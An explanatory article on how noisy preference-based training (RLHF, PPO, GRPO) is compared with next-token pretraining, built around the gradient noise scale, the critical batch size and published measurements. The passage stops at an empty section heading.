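# How noisy learning from human preferences is compared with self-supervised learning

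## The two kinds of training signal

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), given the text so far. Developers train it in stages, which differ in where the correction comes from. In self-supervised learning, the model predicts each next token in a passage, and the passage itself contains the right answer. In learning from human preferences, people judge which of two answers written by the model is better, and training makes answers like the preferred one more likely.

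A model gets most of its knowledge of language and the world from next-token prediction. Preference training, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), came later and turned such models into usable assistants. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits it with the success of ChatGPT's release. Both kinds of training adjust the same network's weights. But a thousand tokens of ordinary text contain about a thousand targets, while a human comparison of two five-hundred-token answers provides only one. How much this disadvantages preference training depends on how training turns examples into changes to the weights.

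### Gradient steps and batches

A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, often billions of adjustable numbers. A loss function measures how badly the model does on one example. The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. A gradient step moves the parameters a short way in the direction opposite to the gradient, which lowers the loss if the step is small enough.

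The loss that developers care about is an average over all the data, and computing its gradient exactly would mean going through all of the data before every step. Training software instead draws a random handful of examples, called a batch, and averages their gradients. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, write the result for a batch of $B$ examples as

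$$G_{\text{est}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \nabla L_{x_i},$$

where $L_{x_i}$ is the loss on example $x_i$. This is an estimate in the same sense as an opinion poll. Another batch would have given a somewhat different direction. Averaged over all the batches that the software might have drawn, the estimate equals the true gradient, and its variance shrinks in proportion to $1/B$. The typical error therefore shrinks only with the square root of $B$: to make the estimate ten times as accurate takes a hundred times as many examples.

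According to McCandlish and colleagues, each step with a very small batch is mostly noise. The errors cancel over many such steps, so training still moves in the right direction, but one larger batch could have made nearly the same progress in a single step. When the batch is very large, two random draws give almost identical gradients, so doubling the batch size barely helps. The gradient noise scale estimates the batch size between these extremes at which the noise and the signal are similar in size. The rule that gradient variance falls as $1/B$ holds strictly only when examples are drawn independently, which is often not the case for preference data.

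### What a passage of text supplies

At each position in a passage of 1,000 tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token in a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next, and the loss for the passage is the sum over positions. One reading therefore yields about a thousand corrections, each tied to a particular place in the text, without anyone having to label the data.

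The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that a next-token target carries at most about 16 bits of information, and guesses about 3 bits for most of training, when context already makes the token fairly predictable. A pass-or-fail verdict on a whole answer carries at most one bit, however long the answer is, and so does a choice between two answers. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) apply the same count to a group of $k$ answers to one prompt, where pass-or-fail rewards provide at most $k$ bits of useful information.

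These are upper limits on what a model could learn, not measurements of what it does learn. They also count the exact wording of a careless internet comment the same way as a mathematical proof. They therefore show that preference data are sparse, but not whether an update computed from those data is noisy.

### Preference training, step by step

InstructGPT, an early assistant from OpenAI, is a convenient example because its developers published the size of nearly every training stage. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started with GPT-3, which was already trained to predict the next token, and fine-tuned it on answers that hired labellers had written to about 13,000 prompts. This fine-tuning still trains the model to predict the next token. One of the paper's illustrative prompts, "List five ideas for how to regain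 enthusiasm for my career", can serve as an example for the remaining stages.

The model, seen as a probability distribution over possible answers, is called the policy. Sampling from it twice can give two different lists. Suppose one list contains a new project, a mentor and three other sensible ideas, while the other contains only four ideas and is repetitive. A person reads both and picks the better one, and this choice is called a comparison. The person doesn't have to explain the choice or say which sentence decided it.

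Many such comparisons, over many prompts, then train a second network, the reward model. It takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. Training adjusts it until the answers people preferred tend to get the higher number. The reward model can then score lists of career advice that no one has read, which is its purpose.

Now the policy answers the career prompt again. Each fresh answer sampled for training is a rollout. The reward model scores it, and Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty for drifting too far from the model they had started with. The training algorithm turns the scores into a policy gradient, an estimate of how to change the policy so that its expected reward rises. Roughly speaking, the tokens of a list that scored better than expected become more likely, and those of a list that scored worse become less likely. The changed policy then produces new rollouts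 and the cycle repeats. (Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and fit the policy to the comparisons directly.)

This process uses human input at only a few points. For InstructGPT, people wrote the initial demonstrations and ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts for the reward model. The reinforcement learning stage used some 31,000 prompts without human labels. The policy produced 256,000 rollouts from these prompts, about eight per prompt, and the reward model scored every one. Unlike additional comparisons, which would have required more human labor, additional rollouts would have required only computation.

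The reward model's gradient is an average over comparisons, and the policy's gradient is an average over rollouts, so noise can enter at either stage. A developer can reduce noise in the policy update by sampling more rollouts, but if the reward model scores long lists too highly, more rollouts will only give a more precise estimate based on the wrong scores.

### PPO and GRPO

Two algorithms for the policy update recur throughout the literature. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the older one, proximal policy optimization (PPO), for simulated robots and video games. PPO collects a batch of rollouts and can take several gradient steps on it, but it removes the benefit of changing a sampled action's probability by more than a set fraction, which was 20% in the InstructGPT runs. It also uses a critic, a second model that predicts the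 expected reward from each point onward. Lambert explains that for language models the critic is typically another copy of the language model and makes a separate prediction at every token. The update depends on how much the result differed from the prediction, so different tokens in the same answer can receive different amounts of credit.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), removes the critic. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt, scores them, subtracts the group's average score from each, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The average serves as a baseline, a value subtracted from the reward to reduce the variance of the policy gradient. If one answer in four scores 1 and the others score 0, the average is 0.25, so before the division the success is 0.75 above average and each failure is 0.25 below. In the basic version,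 every token in an answer gets that answer's value, whether or not the token affected the result.

### Verifiable rewards as a stand-in

Much of the recent evidence about noise in reinforcement learning of language models comes from training with verifiable rewards, not human preferences. In this kind of training, a program checks the answer, for instance by comparing the final number in a solution with the correct one. Lambert lists it as a third branch of later-stage training, alongside instruction tuning and preference tuning, and describes preference-tuning data as noisier.

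Such studies are still relevant because the policy update works the same way wherever the score comes from. In either case, the answers are random samples, the update uses one score to adjust the probabilities of hundreds or thousands of tokens, and the same baselines and batch sizes apply. GRPO, for example, can use a reward model's score or the result of an automatic check without any change to the algorithm.

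These studies leave out human raters, who, unlike a program that compares two numbers, may judge the same pair differently a week later. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants returned after three days to judge 75 pairs of answers that they had already judged, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of cases. This is not a general rate, because the sample is small and the task was unusually personal, with answers that drew on a model's stored memories of the user. Raters also disagree with one another; InstructGPT's labellers agreed 72.6% of the time. Label noise is the part of a judgement that would change with another rater or on another day, and a study with a reliable checker contains almost none of it. Such a study also excludes the errors that a reward model makes when it generalises from its comparisons to new answers.

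The omission also affects the arguments. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, proposes that reinforcement learning works because its few bits all concern the task, while most of the bits in next-token prediction are irrelevant to it. This argument assumes a perfectly specified reward, which is nearly true of a good answer-checker for arithmetic but not of raters who often disagree with themselves.

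Verifiable rewards may not always understate the noise. Lambert points out that rewards that are mostly 0 or 1 make the policy gradient more variable than closely clustered rewards do. A reward model gives graded scores, so a study with pass-or-fail rewards could overstate the noise in a policy update. A reward model also need not learn from human judgments. The one in DeepSeekMath learned from labels set by a rule about correct answers, so its scores contained the model's errors but no noise from raters changing their minds.

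### What counts as one example

Noise scales and batch sizes come in units of examples, and the word covers at least five things.

| Unit | What one of them supplies | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Token | One target in next-token prediction | Existing text |
| Sequence | A passage with a target at nearly every token | Existing text |
| Comparison | One choice between two answers | A person |
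| Rollout | One sampled answer or multi-step attempt, usually with one score | Computation |
| Minute of a rater's time | Anything from several comparisons to a fraction of one | A person |

The choice of unit can change a count of training examples more than tenfold. In one experiment on mathematics problems with automatically checked answers, Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* used about 10,000 problems and 32 answers to each, which is about 10,000 examples if each problem counts as one and 320,000 if each answer does. DeepSeekMath gives a training batch size of 1,024, with 64 answers per question, but doesn't specify the unit. The batch could therefore hold 1,024 answers to 16 questions or 65,536 answers to 1,024 questions.

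In InstructGPT, the way comparisons were grouped into batches affected the training itself. To save time, labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers implies 36 comparisons, so a batch of 64 prompts for the reward model could contain up to 2,304. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the comparisons together as separate examples, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, because comparisons from the same ranking are strongly correlated. They fixed this by treating all the comparisons from one prompt as one element of the batch. Dividing the variance by 2,304 would have been wrong, because the batch contained far fewer than 2,304 independent pieces of evidence. The reinforcement learning stage also had two batch sizes. The policy produced 512 rollouts at a time, but each gradient step averaged over only 64 of them.

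Rater time is the least standard unit, because the time spent on one comparison varies widely. Raters in *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), a study of individual differences in judgement, took about 57 seconds on average to give a verdict alone, and about six minutes when they also explained their reasoning aloud. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), which used deliberately hard queries and long answers, a simple choice between two answers took 419 seconds. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a set of reward models, reports 10 seconds to 5 minutes per pair, at a cost of $0.10 to $0.70. Across these studies, one minute of rater time yields between a seventh of a comparison and six comparisons. A single comparison in a dataset may also represent several people's work, as in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open collection of human preferences that required three to five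 independent annotators for each sample.

A batch size of 512 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the 512 items are, how independent they are, and whether a person had to read them. Once those details are known, one can ask how many examples training must average for next-token prediction, reward models and policies before an update points mostly in the right direction.

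## The gradient noise scale and the critical batch size

A batch is large enough when a bigger one would hardly improve the step. McCandlish and colleagues calculated how much a single step can lower the average loss when it follows a noisy gradient. How this improvement changes with batch size depends on one quantity, the gradient noise scale. They then trained models on images, text and video games at many batch sizes to test whether the noise scale roughly predicted where larger batches stopped making training faster.

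### The best step along a noisy gradient

Let $\theta$ stand for all the model's parameters, $G$ for the true gradient and $\epsilon$ for the learning rate, which sets the length of a step. Over a very short step, the gradient alone determines how far the loss falls. Over a longer one the slope changes along the way, and a matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian $H$, describes this curvature. Stepping against a direction $V$ changes the loss to approximately

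$$L(\theta - \epsilon V) \approx L(\theta) - \epsilon\, G^T V + \tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon^2\, V^T H V.$$

The second term is the gain from going downhill, and the third is how much curvature reduces that gain. If the step followed the true gradient, so that $V = G$, the best learning rate would be $\epsilon_{\max} = |G|^2 / (G^T H G)$, where $|G|^2$ is the squared length of the gradient. At that rate, the loss would fall by $\Delta L_{\max} = |G|^4 / (2\, G^T H G)$.

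Real training has to use the batch estimate $G_{\text{est}}$ instead. On average, the second term stays the same, because the errors cancel. They don't cancel in the third term, which involves squares. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of single-example gradients, the expected loss after a step with a batch of $B$ examples is

$$\mathbb{E}[L(\theta - \epsilon G_{\text{est}})] = L(\theta) - \epsilon |G|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon^2 \left( G^T H G + \frac{\operatorname{tr}(H\Sigma)}{B} \right).$$

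The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Here it adds up the noise in all directions, weighted by how sharply the loss curves in each. In this approximation, noise makes a step less effective only because the loss curves. If the slope were constant, a noisy step would reduce the loss as much on average as a noiseless one.

The expected loss is lowest where its derivative with respect to $\epsilon$ is zero, which happens at $\epsilon = |G|^2 / (G^T H G + \operatorname{tr}(H\Sigma)/B)$. Dividing top and bottom by $G^T H G$ gives the central result:

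$$\epsilon_{\text{opt}} = \frac{\epsilon_{\max}}{1 + \mathcal{B}_{\text{noise}}/B}, \qquad \Delta L_{\text{opt}} = \frac{\Delta L_{\max}}{1 + \mathcal{B}_{\text{noise}}/B}, \qquad \mathcal{B}_{\text{noise}} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(H\Sigma)}{G^T H G}.$$

$\mathcal{B}_{\text{noise}}$ is the gradient noise scale, measured in examples. With a batch of that size, the best step is half as long as it would be with a perfect gradient, and it makes half the progress. If the batch is a hundred times smaller, a step makes about 1% of the possible progress, and doubling the batch nearly doubles that. A step with a batch a hundred times larger than the noise scale already makes 99% of the possible progress, so doubling the batch adds only half a percentage point.

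### The simple form

A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with a billion times a billion entries, so nobody computes it in full. McCandlish and colleagues therefore assume that the loss curves equally in every direction, which makes $H$ a multiple of the identity matrix. It then cancels:

$$\mathcal{B}_{\text{simple}} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}{|G|^2}.$$

The simple noise scale is the total variance of a single example's gradient divided by the squared length of the average gradient. Most published noise scales use this definition.

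McCandlish and colleagues call the assumption unrealistic, but report that the two versions usually differ only by a small constant factor. An invented model with two parameters shows how they can differ. Suppose the true gradient is 1 for each parameter, and the loss curves ten times as sharply along the first as along the second. If the single-example variances are 380 and 20, the simple noise scale is 400/2 = 200, while the full one is (10 × 380 + 20)/11, or about 347. If the variances are swapped, the simple noise scale is still 200, but the full one drops to about 53. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) uses a larger model of the same type to make the related point that a bigger batch improves the signal-to-noise ratio unevenly across parameters. At a given batch size, some parameters may have a clean gradient while others receive mostly noise.

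The simple form also has a meaning that doesn't depend on curvature at all. As OpenAI's *How AI training scales* (2018), a companion post, explains, the expected squared error of a batch gradient, relative to the squared length of the true one, is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[|G_{\text{est}} - G|^2\right]}{|G|^2} = \frac{\mathcal{B}_{\text{simple}}}{B}.$$

When the batch size equals the noise scale, the error in the gradient estimate is as large as the true gradient. The noise scale doesn't depend on the units of loss or reward. Multiplying every reward by ten makes both the variance and the squared gradient a hundred times larger, so their ratio stays the same. The noise scale can therefore be used to compare next-token prediction with a policy gradient, even though their losses measure different things, as long as one keeps track of what counts as an example.

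### Trading steps for examples

So far this concerns one step. To cover a whole training run, take the progress that one step with a perfect gradient would make. With batches of size $B$, the same progress takes $1 + \mathcal{B}/B$ steps, where $\mathcal{B}$ is the noise scale, and therefore $B + \mathcal{B}$ examples. Adding this up over the run gives the number of steps $S$ and the number of examples $E$ needed to reach a chosen level of performance:

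$$S = S_{\min}\left(1 + \frac{\mathcal{B}_{\text{crit}}}{B}\right), \qquad E = E_{\min}\left(1 + \frac{B}{\mathcal{B}_{\text{crit}}}\right), \qquad \mathcal{B}_{\text{crit}} = \frac{E_{\min}}{S_{\min}}.$$

$S_{\min}$ is the number of steps that training would need with enormous batches, and $E_{\min}$ is the number of examples it would need with tiny ones. The theory predicts that the critical batch size, $\mathcal{B}_{\text{crit}}$, roughly equals the noise scale averaged over the run. Researchers compute the noise scale from gradients, often in a single run, but they find the critical batch size by training repeatedly at different batch sizes and fitting this curve to the results.

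Take an invented task that needs at least 1,000 steps and at least 1 million examples, so that its critical batch size is 1,000.

| Batch size | Relative to critical | Steps | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | One tenth | 11,000 (11 × minimum) | 1.1 million (1.1 × minimum) |
| 1,000 | Equal | 2,000 (2 × minimum) | 2 million (2 × minimum) |
| 10,000 | Ten times | 1,100 (1.1 × minimum) | 11 million (11 × minimum) |

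Nothing abrupt happens at the critical size. It is a compromise at which training uses twice the minimum of both steps and examples. Which way to depart from it depends on what is expensive. Text is plentiful, so a developer in a hurry can accept wasted examples in exchange for fewer steps. Wasting comparisons is harder to justify when people have to make each one. (The count covers examples processed, so a comparison that the model sees in two passes counts twice.)

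Some papers define the critical batch size differently. *OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an open collection of noise-scale measurements, defines it as the batch size at which training needs 20% more examples than with small batches, instead of twice as many. On the curve above, that batch size is one fifth of $\mathcal{B}_{\text{crit}}$, so two studies could report critical batch sizes that differ by a factor of five for identical training runs.

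The last of the three formulas, $E_{\min} = \mathcal{B}_{\text{crit}} \times S_{\min}$, also shows that noise matters even when training time is unlimited. If one task has ten times the critical batch size of another and the same minimum number of steps, the minimum number of examples it needs is ten times as large. Small batches keep the number of examples close to that minimum but cannot lower the minimum itself.

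### Estimating the noise scale from two batch sizes

Nobody knows the true gradient, so its length has to come from noisy ones. McCandlish and colleagues use the fact that noise makes a batch gradient longer on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[|G_{\text{est}}|^2\right] = |G|^2 + \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}{B}.$$

Let $q_m$ be the measured squared length for small batches of $m$ examples, and $q_n$ the one for large batches of $n$ examples. This gives two equations with two unknowns, and their solution is

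$$|G|^2 \approx \frac{n\,q_n - m\,q_m}{n - m}, \qquad \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma) \approx \frac{q_m - q_n}{1/m - 1/n}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average squared length of the gradient is 104 for batches of 10 and 14 for batches of 100. Then $|G|^2$ is (1,400 − 1,040)/90 = 4, and the variance is 90/0.09 = 1,000. The simple noise scale is 1,000/4 = 250 examples.

These measurements require almost no extra computation when many processors share the work of training. Each processor computes a gradient from its own part of the batch, and the software then averages these gradients into one. The two numbers required are the gradient lengths before and after averaging.

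The subtraction in the formula for $|G|^2$ can magnify measurement errors. In the example, the true gradient contributes 4 of the 14 units measured for the large batch. If the true gradient were ten times shorter, it would contribute 0.04 out of 10.04, and the rest would be noise. The table shows the effect of a small measurement error in each case.

| | Stronger signal | Weaker signal |
|---|---|---|
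| True $\lvert G\rvert^2$ | 4 | 0.04 |
| Single-example variance, $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$ | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| True noise scale | 250 | 25,000 |
| Average squared length, batch of 10 | 104 | 100.04 |
| Average squared length, batch of 100 | 14 | 10.04 |
| Estimated noise scale if the last figure comes out 1% too high | 240 | About 6,600 |
| Estimated noise scale if it comes out 1% too low | 261 | Negative |

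A 1% error hardly matters with the stronger signal, but with the weaker one it makes the estimate almost four times too small or gives the squared length of the gradient, $|G|^2$, an impossible negative value. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, also got some negative values for $|G|^2$ from single measurements when they compared batches of 1 and 64 in real language models. They averaged over 4,096 batches before taking the ratio.

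The separate estimates of signal and variance are correct on average, but their ratio is not, so McCandlish and colleagues smooth each estimate over many training steps before dividing. *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale* (Gray, Tiwari and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations with a known noise scale. For the same number of examples processed, the estimate was most certain when the small batch was as small as possible, and the size of the large batch made no difference.

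However, changing the batch sizes can't make up for too little data. If the average squared length of the gradient is uncertain by 1% and the signal accounts for only 0.4% of it, the signal can't be distinguished from zero, and the measurement gives only a lower limit on the noise scale. So the estimator is least reliable for the noisiest kinds of training.

### How far the batch gradient points from the true one

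A noise scale in the thousands is hard to picture. The angle between the batch gradient and the true gradient is easier, and its cosine is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, give an approximation for its expected value. For an unbiased gradient estimate, it is

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos(G_{\text{est}}, G)] \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \mathcal{B}_{\text{simple}}/B}}.$$

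The batch gradient's component along the true gradient has an average length of $|G|$. The whole batch gradient has a typical length of $\sqrt{|G|^2 + \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)/B}$, and the cosine is roughly the first length divided by the second. This approximation is good if batch gradients all have about the same length, and less good if a few rare batches produce much longer ones.

| Batch size relative to noise scale | Expected cosine | Corresponding angle | Share of the best possible progress per step |
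|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | 0.01 | 89° | 0.01% |
| 1/100 | 0.10 | 84° | 1% |
| 1/10 | 0.30 | 72° | 9% |
| 1 | 0.71 | 45° | 50% |
| 10 | 0.95 | 18° | 91% |
| 100 | 0.995 | 6° | 99% |

The last column is the square of the cosine, and it assumes equal curvature in every direction and the best step size for each batch. A batch gradient at 84° to the true gradient has a cosine of 0.1 with it. In a model with a billion parameters, a randomly chosen direction would typically have a cosine of around 0.00003, which is thousands of times smaller. Training on batches this noisy can work, provided that it takes many short steps.

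Wei and colleagues tested the formula on two simulated control tasks, balancing a pendulum and making a two-legged robot run, with rewards computed automatically by the simulator. They averaged about two million attempts to closely approximate the true gradient. They then used measurements at a batch size of 65,536 to predict the cosine at six smaller sizes. The median error was 0.003 for the running robot and 0.015 for the pendulum. They have no such measurements for language models, where averaging two million attempts would take far more computation.

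If a gradient estimate is biased, as it can be when it relies on an imperfect critic, the right-hand side needs an additional factor below 1, and larger batches bring the estimate closer to the wrong direction.

### From a small autoencoder to Dota

To test the theory, McCandlish and colleagues trained models across a wide range of batch sizes, tuning the learning rate separately for each. For several levels of performance, they recorded how many steps and examples the fastest run needed, and fitted the trade-off curve. Their results, averaged over training, include the following.

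| Task | Unit | Critical batch size | Simple noise scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, house numbers | Image | 40 | 2 |
| Variational autoencoder, house numbers | Image | 200 | 10 |
| Classifier, house numbers | Image | 500 | 4,000 |
| Classifier, ImageNet photographs | Image | 15,000 | 30,000 |
| Next-token prediction, Billion Word | Token | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| Seven Atari games | Frame | 400–8,000 | 1,000–20,000 |
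| Dota, one against one | Frame | 3,000,000 | 300,000 |
| Dota, five against five | Frame | Over 8,000,000 (estimate) | 24,000,000 |

An autoencoder learns to compress an image and reconstruct it. McCandlish and colleagues also put its critical batch size at roughly 20 images, between 10 at the start of training and the average of 40. Dota 2, a strategy game in which two teams of five normally compete, is at the other end of the range.

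Across these tasks, the noise scale predicts the critical batch size to within roughly a factor of ten or twenty. That is impressive given that the quantities vary by a factor of more than 100,000, but it is too coarse to settle small differences between tasks. The noise scale was eight times too high for the house-number classifier and ten times too low for one-against-one Dota, and McCandlish and colleagues had no explanation for the pattern. The most extreme case, five-against-five Dota, doesn't test the prediction. Repeated runs weren't feasible, so their lower limit for the critical batch size is the batch size that the Dota team had already chosen.

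The house-number results are the closest parallel to the contrast between text prediction and learning from human preferences, because an autoencoder has a target at every pixel while a classifier gets one label for the whole image. McCandlish and colleagues expected generative models to have smaller noise scales, since they may get more information from each example, and they did. The size of the difference depends heavily on the measure: the classifier's noise scale was 2,000 times the autoencoder's, but its critical batch size was only about 12 times as large. The two models also differed in architecture, so the density of the targets may not explain the whole gap.

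The game results show how much gradient noise can vary in reinforcement learning, even when the reward comes from the game rather than from human judgement. For Atari, McCandlish and colleagues used A2C, a policy-gradient method with a critic. The trade-off curves generally fitted the prediction, though Beam Rider departed from it at very small batch sizes, and the curves for some games were ragged because each rested on a single run. Pong, the easiest game, had much less noise than the others. According to OpenAI, the best batch sizes for Pong and five-against-five Dota differ by a factor of more than 10,000. McCandlish and colleagues suspect that Dota's gradients are more variable because the game has a greater variety of situations. They also expect long games and rare rewards to raise the noise scale.

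Reinforcement learning is therefore not always noisier than next-token prediction. Counted in frames and tokens, the critical batch sizes for Atari games were at least ten times smaller than the language model's, while Dota's was far larger. This comparison is loose, because the language model's 100,000 tokens came from only 5,000 separate passages of 20 tokens each, and the Atari software collected frames in runs of five from each copy of the game, where neighbouring frames look much alike. Neither Atari nor Dota closely resembles the case of a language model that receives one score after writing several hundred tokens.

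### Where the theory stops holding

The noise scale rises as training approaches a minimum of the loss, because the true gradient shrinks while the differences between examples remain. McCandlish and colleagues found that it typically grew by a factor of ten or more during a run. In the language model, the critical batch size went from 700 tokens at the start to an average of 100,000. OpenAI's explanation is that a network first learns obvious features, such as the edges that appear in almost every picture, which take only a few examples to learn, and later learns rarer and more complicated ones. Larger language models reached higher noise scales than smaller ones, but the noise scale was about the same at equal loss.

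In theory, the batch size should grow in proportion to the square root of the noise scale. For the house-number classifier, this was predicted to save only about 4%. The actual improvement was modest, though larger than predicted in some runs.

The learning rate also affects the measurement. McCandlish and colleagues describe the ratio of learning rate to batch size as a kind of temperature. When it is high, the parameters bounce around far from the minimum, where the true gradient is larger and the noise scale is therefore smaller. When they temporarily lowered this ratio by a factor of 16, the noise scale rose by a factor of 16 and later returned to roughly its old value. A learning rate that is too low can therefore make a task look noisier than it is. Gray and colleagues repeated the test on a 111-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Its noise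 scale responded as predicted to changes in the learning rate, but not to changes in the batch size. Aach and colleagues found that well-tuned runs with different batch sizes had similar noise scales throughout training, which suggests that comparisons are sound if each run has a good learning rate.

McCandlish and colleagues observed that even in well-tuned runs, updates tended to become about twice as long as the best single step, which is the step the derivation assumes. In the quadratic approximation, a step that long gains nothing on average, yet the models kept learning, probably because the parameters swing back and forth in sharply curved directions while making slow progress in others. The single-step formula therefore poorly describes how much progress each update makes. The trade-off curve still fitted most runs well, because it depends only on the relative speed of training at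 different batch sizes.

The derivation also assumes that the optimizer, the rule that turns a gradient into an update, is plain gradient descent, which moves every parameter in proportion to its gradient. Most language models are trained with Adam, which divides each parameter's recent average gradient by a measure of that gradient's typical size. A parameter with very noisy gradients contributes heavily to $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$, but Adam shrinks its updates.

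In *Adaptive Batch Sizes Using Non-Euclidean Gradient Noise Scales*, Naganuma, Gupta and colleagues (2026) derive a replacement noise scale for a simpler relative of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient component. They add up the standard deviations of the components, divide by the sum of their absolute gradients, and square the result. For the two-parameter model above, this gives about 144, compared with 200 from the usual simple form. Adam isn't identical to this sign-based method, so the new formula doesn't fully solve the problem either.

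Adam and many other optimizers also use momentum, a running average of gradients from successive steps. *Denoise First, Orthogonalize Later* (2026), a study of the optimizer Muon, found that this averaging kept updates well aligned with the signal even when small batches made each gradient very noisy. A noise scale computed from single batches doesn't account for the averaging. McCandlish and colleagues still found that their predictions held approximately with momentum and Adam, although with Adam the best learning rate grew more slowly than the batch size in some tasks. Later tests on transformer language models have been less favourable, and Merrill and colleagues found the noise scale too unreliable to use as a proxy for the critical batch size.

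The noise scale measures only how much the update direction varies between examples. An error that all examples share, such as a reward model's inflated scores for long answers, is part of $G$ and counts as signal. The theory also concerns only the training loss, so it can't show whether a reward model that fits its comparisons will score new answers correctly.

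## Measured noise in self-supervised pretraining

Self-supervised training on ordinary text, usually called pretraining, can process hundreds of billions of tokens in a single run, so a poor choice of batch size wastes a lot of time or compute. Several groups have therefore measured how much noise there is to average out, using either the noise scale or the critical batch size. Late in training, most results of both kinds lie between a few hundred thousand and a few million tokens, but the two measures disagree more than the theory suggests.

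### The 2020 law and GPT-3

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on web pages. They found that the critical batch size followed the loss:

$$\mathcal{B}_{\text{crit}}(L) \approx \frac{2 \times 10^8}{L^{1/0.21}} \text{ tokens}.$$

Here $L$ is the average loss per token, computed with natural logarithms. The critical batch size roughly doubles each time the loss falls by 13%. The formula gives about 270,000 tokens at a loss of 4 and about 1.1 million at a loss of 3. For the largest models that Kaplan and colleagues could train, the critical batch size reached 1 to 2 million tokens by the end of training. They compared two models of different sizes and concluded that model size affected the critical batch size only through the loss the model had reached. The noise scale roughly matched the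 measured critical batch sizes.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that OpenAI measured the noise scale while training GPT-3, the model from which InstructGPT later started, and used it to guide the choice of batch size. The smallest of the eight GPT-3 models, with 125 million parameters, used batches of 0.5 million tokens, and the largest, with 175 billion, used 3.2 million. Every run started with batches of 32,000 tokens and reached full size after 4 to 12 billion of its 300 billion tokens. Because the noise scale only guided these batch sizes, they are weaker evidence of how noisy the training was than a measurement would be.

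### Why the noise grows

The average gradient shrinks during training, but in text much of the variance between examples remains, because people could always have written something else.

Suppose that after a certain phrase half of all writers continue with "tea" and half with "coffee", and that the model gives "tea" a probability of $p$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the model's score for "tea" is $p - 1$ when the next word is "tea" and $p$ when it is "coffee". Its average is $p - 0.5$, which disappears once the model has learned the right probability. Its variance is 0.25 whatever the value of $p$. For this one score, then,

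$$\mathcal{B}_{\text{simple}} = \frac{0.25}{(p - 0.5)^2}.$$

When $p$ is 0.9, the noise scale is less than 2 examples. It rises to 25 at 0.6 and 2,500 at 0.51. By then the model has almost finished learning, but each example still pushes the score about as hard as before, in one direction or the other. By contrast, a predictable token, such as the second half of a famous name, contributes almost nothing to the average or the variance once the model is nearly certain of it. The remaining noise comes mainly from choices that the context doesn't determine.

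For the same reason, Kaplan and colleagues expect the noise scale to grow without limit as the loss approaches its lowest possible value, which is above zero for natural language. In their formula, this happens as the loss approaches zero instead, but the simplification mattered little because none of their models seemed close to the minimum.

The gradient variance may also rise. In *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?*, Fazla, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026) moved the parameters of untrained language models, with 100 million to 1 billion parameters, increasing distances in random directions. The part of the variance above a constant floor grew roughly in proportion to the distance in the smallest model, and to the distance to the power 1.49 in the largest. They shifted the output layer more than the rest to imitate training, but training doesn't move parameters in random directions.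 The experiment is good evidence that the variance depends on more than the text, but it doesn't show how much of the growth in a real run comes from the movement of the parameters.

### Noise scales in 178 language-model runs

Aach and colleagues recorded noise scales in 433 training runs for OpenGNS, the broadest set of measurements. Of these runs, 178 trained language models with 22 million to 1 billion parameters, each on 20 billion tokens of web text, and the rest trained image classifiers and image generators. The language models' noise scales rose to about a million tokens, and those of well-tuned runs ended between 500,000 and 1 million. These values are close to the 2020 figures, although the data differed and the training recipe was newer.

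The measured noise scale depends heavily on tuning. When Aach and colleagues changed only the learning rate, by factors of 8 and 16, the noise scale varied by nearly a factor of ten. Data order can also affect it. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026), models with 14 to 70 million parameters often had higher noise scales late in training when they were trained on texts in random order than when the texts were ordered by linguistic features. The differences were smaller at 1 billion parameters.

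Language models of different sizes had roughly the same noise scale at equal loss, and the larger ones ended up noisier mainly because they reached lower losses. A developer could therefore estimate the noise of a large run from a small one, at least within the range tested and with a setup that keeps the best learning rate stable as models get wider.

Aach and colleagues found the noise scale a less reliable guide to the critical batch size. It tended to be too low for language models and image generators, and too high for classifiers. Changing the permitted overhead from 20% to 10%, 30% or 50% altered the size of the gap but not its direction. The gap may arise because a few tokens are extremely common and most are rare, which makes the curvature of the loss much greater in some directions than in others. The simple noise scale assumes that the curvature is the same in every direction.

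### Branching runs from a checkpoint

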